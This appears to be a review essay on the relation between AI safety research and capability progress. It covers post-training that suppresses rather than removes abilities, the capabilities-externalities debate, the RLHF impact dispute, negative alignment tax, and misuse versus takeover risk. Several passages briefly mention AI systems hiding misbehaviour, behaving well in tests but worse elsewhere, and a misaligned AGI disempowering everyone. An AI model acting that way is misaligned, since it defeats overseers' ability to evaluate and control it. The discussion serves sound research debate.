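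*EvalSafetyGap* reviews research that has found specific components associated with refusal in some model families. This fits the idea that refusal is partly separate from knowledge and reasoning. However, *EvalSafetyGap* warns against concluding that safety as a whole is just a filter attached to the model, or that post-training never changes how a model reasons.

Removing an ability is harder to demonstrate than suppressing it. If a developer left texts about a dangerous subject out of the training data, testers would have to make the model willing to answer and then try hard to recover the ability to show that this had worked. They could describe the result using the measure of task complexity used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues. If a program of a few hundred bytes restores the ability, training had only suppressed it. If nobody can find a program that uses the model and is much shorter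 than one that works without it, the weights probably contain little of what the task requires.

The same question applies to the reasoning that models lose in safety training. DirectRefusal trains a model on very short thinking, and the model may then think too briefly on mathematics problems that need long thinking. If so, much of the 30.9-point loss in s1.1-32B could be suppressed ability, and a prompt that got the model to think at length again might recover it. If the training overwrote something the model needs for mathematics, longer thinking would not help. Accuracy after training is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to try to restore the lost performance to tell which happened.

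## Whether safety research can avoid advancing capability

Comparing one model's scores before and after safety training doesn't show what happens when other developers use the method in their next products. A method could leave every benchmark score unchanged and still speed up AI development, for example by turning a model that nobody would pay for into one that millions of people use. AI safety researchers disagree about whether their field can avoid this effect and whether it should try.

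### Measuring both effects

Dan Hendrycks, who worked on *Safetywashing* with Ren and colleagues, thinks researchers can separate safety from capability by measuring both. In 2022, he and Mantas Mazeika asked researchers to report each new method's effect on a safety goal, such as detecting unusual inputs, and on ordinary performance, such as accuracy in recognising images. They call gains in ordinary performance "capabilities externalities" and recommend work that has almost none. A method that improves both safety and ordinary performance has an uncertain effect on overall risk, because a more intelligent model may have fewer accidents but can do more damage if someone misuses it.

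Some safety researchers argue that they have to advance capability to study future dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many other people already advance it, and that safety researchers can use the results when they arrive.

Under this rule, much of what researchers call alignment would not clearly count as safety work. Ren and colleagues found a 62.1% correlation between general capability and ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Defenders of alignment research distinguish capability from "aimability", meaning how easily people can direct a system towards a goal. Ren and colleagues regard many such distinctions as empty in practice, because the usual benchmarks mostly measure how much people like a model's answers, and people prefer answers from more capable models.

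*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes using this measurement to decide funding. Its fund would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with general capability is below a threshold, although the paper concedes that capability and alignment are "not canonically distinguishable". The rule would be hard to apply because Ren and colleagues' correlations compare finished models, so they show which tests track general capability but not what a particular project contributes. If a team invented a cheaper way to train any model and tried it only on a test of social bias, the project could still fall below the threshold.

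Testing the same model with and without a new method is more informative, but it doesn't capture the ideas that other people take from the work. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, is a disputed case. Critics expect its tools to help developers find faults faster, much as a debugger helps a programmer. In one online exchange, a defender of measurement asked for one major advance that this research had decisively influenced. Someone suggested Hyena Hierarchy, a model design for handling long texts, because its paper cites interpretability research, but a citation is weak evidence that the design depended on that research.

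### Systems and research

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are mainly properties of AI systems, and that the terms fit research badly because nobody can reliably predict where a discovery will lead. For example, early physicists studied the motions of the stars and found laws that also apply to objects on Earth. In AI, a model that finds mistakes in other models' work can catch misbehaviour, but it can also clean up the training data for a more capable system. In one study, such models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless".

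Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they expect different things to go wrong. Ngo thinks most machine learning research belongs to neither category, because it improves performance on narrow tasks and is unlikely to affect AI more broadly.

Ngo prefers to classify research by the questions it addresses. He favours work on rare, worst-case failures over work on average performance, and work that explains a model's internal reasoning over work that only shapes its behaviour. He uses "alignment research" only for work with both features, and "capabilities research" for engineering that improves average performance.

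Hendrycks and Ngo could therefore disagree about the same project. A theory of how neural networks represent goals would be alignment research by Ngo's definition even if it also helped developers build more capable models, but Hendrycks would count that side effect against it.

### Time and the order of discoveries

Much of the dispute concerns when developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argues that safety advances almost always bring AGI closer. Companies quickly use any method that makes AI do what people want, both to sell products and to build coding assistants that can help their own programmers develop the next system.

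Critch wants safety researchers to think about who will use their results, instead of assuming that anything labelled "safety" must help. He doesn't conclude that safety research should stop, or even that faster progress is always bad. If AGI arrived later, it might have far more computing power available and improve more abruptly. His argument is most convincing for methods that make models easier to direct. A test that exposes a dangerous flaw could instead delay a product.

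Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the stricter view that most research that advances both safety and capability does more harm than good, even if it advances safety more. In his simplified model, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are four 25-year pieces that extra people can't speed up, because each step in a piece depends on the one before.

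Suppose safety research requires 900 years of work that can be done in parallel, plus some pieces that each take 25 years of sequential work. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A discovery that completes all the parallel work but brings AGI two years closer would leave only 24 years, too few to finish the sequential pieces. If AGI were 40 years away, the same discovery would help greatly, because 38 years would remain. Whether such a discovery helps therefore depends on how much of the work must happen in sequence and how much time is left, and nobody knows either.

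Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. If he is right, time matters most in that later period, but faster development can still do harm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, AI systems at any given level of ability have half as long to help with safety research before better ones replace them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that AI may speed up safety research less than capability research, because safety is harder to measure and a system may hide its misbehaviour.

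### The case for a negative tax

Safety training sometimes improves a model's scores, an effect called a negative alignment tax. The 2024 essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* presents this as the best outcome. The essay assumes that the pressure to build more capable AI is too strong to resist. If a safety method also makes AI more capable, even a company that cares only about profit has a reason to adopt it.

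The essay reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed with the statement that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capability work. The survey doesn't show how many reject Soares's view, since he also supports some theoretical work that might advance capability.

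One objection readers of the essay raised is that making AI more useful on average doesn't necessarily make safe AGI easier to build than dangerous AGI. Suppose dangerous AGI would take 10 years to build and safe AGI would take 12. A method that shortens both by two years has a negative tax in the usual sense, but safe AGI would still come two years after dangerous AGI, and people would have less time to do anything about it.

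Another objection is that the gain in ability may not come from the safety part of a method. When people rate a model's replies, they usually reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. If they rewarded only helpfulness, the model might become even more useful, because it would refuse less. The essay's supporters reply, correctly, that GPT-4 differs from its base model in far more than its refusals, but this doesn't show that the safety part added as much usefulness as it took away. To find out, researchers would have to train one version of the same model for helpfulness alone and another for both qualities, then compare them.

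### Human feedback as a test case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method in this dispute. People compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes the first model more likely to give replies the second model scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought researchers needed a basic solution before they could tackle harder alignment problems.

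Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published soon after ChatGPT's release. He argued that safety researchers contribute only a small part of capability progress, because they are few and aren't trying to speed it up. He also argued that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became important to their business. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

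Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. In his view, RLHF was nearly the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT's success, and the race it set off between Google and Microsoft, had done as much for AI capability research as $10 billion of investment.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than this suggests. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have had an effect of this size. He thought ChatGPT had probably brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected more of the new money to go directly towards AGI than Christiano did. He also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so by his figures RLHF brought powerful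 AI at least four to eight weeks closer.

### What would count as evidence

Christiano's main evidence was a comparison of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The first had learned by imitating good answers and the second through RLHF, and he thought the difference in quality was real but modest. In his view, ChatGPT became popular mainly because its chat interface was free and convenient, and because few people had noticed how good language models already were. Other participants warned that the two models might also differ in their original training data.

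Habryka thought that average quality was the wrong thing to compare, because a company also has to prevent embarrassing failures. He pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile conversations. According to an outside guess, Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took its failures as evidence that imitation alone could not produce a chatbot that companies could sell. Others thought the cause might be poor training data. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Sydney without RLHF, its failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's.

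They also disagreed about whether other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano pointed out that a different OpenAI team, under John Schulman, had built ChatGPT. Habryka didn't count this as independent evidence, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened to arguments against the work. Habryka would have found RLHF teams at companies with no ties to Christiano's circle more convincing.

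Another participant argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, and that otherwise it had been harmful. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. If B is the benefit of the work, H is the harm, and a share r of both would have happened anyway, the net effect is

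(1 − r)(B − H)

A larger r makes the effect smaller but can't turn a benefit into a harm. The result changes if the shares differ. For example, if companies would have developed the profitable part of RLHF without Christiano but neglected what it taught researchers about safety, his work looks better.

Exam results alone can't settle whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) advances capability, because they may not reflect how much more usable it makes a product. GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions was almost the same before and after RLHF. Habryka's concern was that a more usable product attracts money, which pays for more capable systems.

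### Access gained through trust

An AI system that follows instructions reliably can gain resources without becoming more skilled. More people use it, investors pay for more computers, and organisations let it handle their files and accounts. A visible constraint has the same effect in the trust game, where Ann will trust Bob only if she knows that he can't betray her. Conversely, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may slow capability development, because developers can't make good use of uncontrollable systems for automated research.

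In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, but offered the public only Fable 5.1, the version with extra classifiers. The classifiers reduced what each user could do with the model but let far more people use it.

A rough calculation shows why a developer might want such safeguards even if they lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the public version completed about 8% fewer tasks than the restricted one. If each user gives either version the same number of similar tasks, the public version would complete more tasks in total with only about 9% more users.

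Wider access can also increase the total harm. Suppose people give a system a million tasks a year, and it makes a serious mistake on one in 1,000, or 1,000 mistakes in total. If an improvement reduces the rate to one in 10,000, and people respond by giving the system 100 million tasks a year, it makes 10,000 serious mistakes. The benefits may still outweigh the harm, but a lower error rate doesn't mean that fewer people get hurt. The danger is greater if the system behaves well in tests and worse elsewhere, because people then trust it more than they should.

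Christiano still opposes keeping AI unreliable to slow its adoption. He compares it to fighting tax reform in the hope that people who suffer under a bad system will vote against new taxes. He also thinks that withholding methods like RLHF would lead people to underestimate what AI can do, and that progress would speed up suddenly when they found out. One reader replied that people might use the extra time to agree not to rush ahead. So the value of a delay depends on what governments and companies would do with it.

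### Power for whoever steers

Reliable steering can also make the person who controls a system more powerful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that if AGI would be powerful enough to take over the world for its own purposes, as is commonly feared, an aligned AGI would be powerful enough to do so for its owner.

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and informants, who can refuse orders, leak secrets or change sides. Machines that always obeyed would remove this limit and give their owner more power, even if they were no more capable than disobedient machines.

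Some alignment methods already make it easier to build harmful systems. Bai and colleagues acknowledged in their paper on Constitutional AI that their method could do this. Someone could use it to train a censor by replacing the list of ethical principles with a list of banned political opinions. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship.

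According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, the risk of misuse depends on the method and on who can use it. Training a model to be helpful and honest also makes it more useful to criminals, while training it to be harmless counteracts this. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to jailbreak it. Changing its goals by further training requires special access from the developer or a copy of the weights, so publishing the weights increases this risk.

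Neither work recommends giving up on alignment. *Position* cites cases in which people took their own lives after conversations with badly aligned chatbots, and warns that mistakes will do more damage as AI systems act with less supervision. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a misaligned AGI could disempower everyone, including its owner. Such a system would be a poor tool for a dictator's long-term plans because it would not reliably follow them, but a partly aligned system might follow orders long enough to cause a single catastrophe. Keeping AI unreliable is therefore a bad way to stop people from misusing it.

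Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some forms of alignment could reduce the risk of an AI takeover without increasing the risk of misuse. An AGI aligned with the interests of everyone who could be harmed would not help one group dominate the rest. A system with narrow, limited goals might also have less reason to seek power. But a company or government that built an AGI to serve everyone would have to accept that the AGI might refuse its builder's orders. They therefore consider good governance essential, along with technical measures that make systems harder to misuse.
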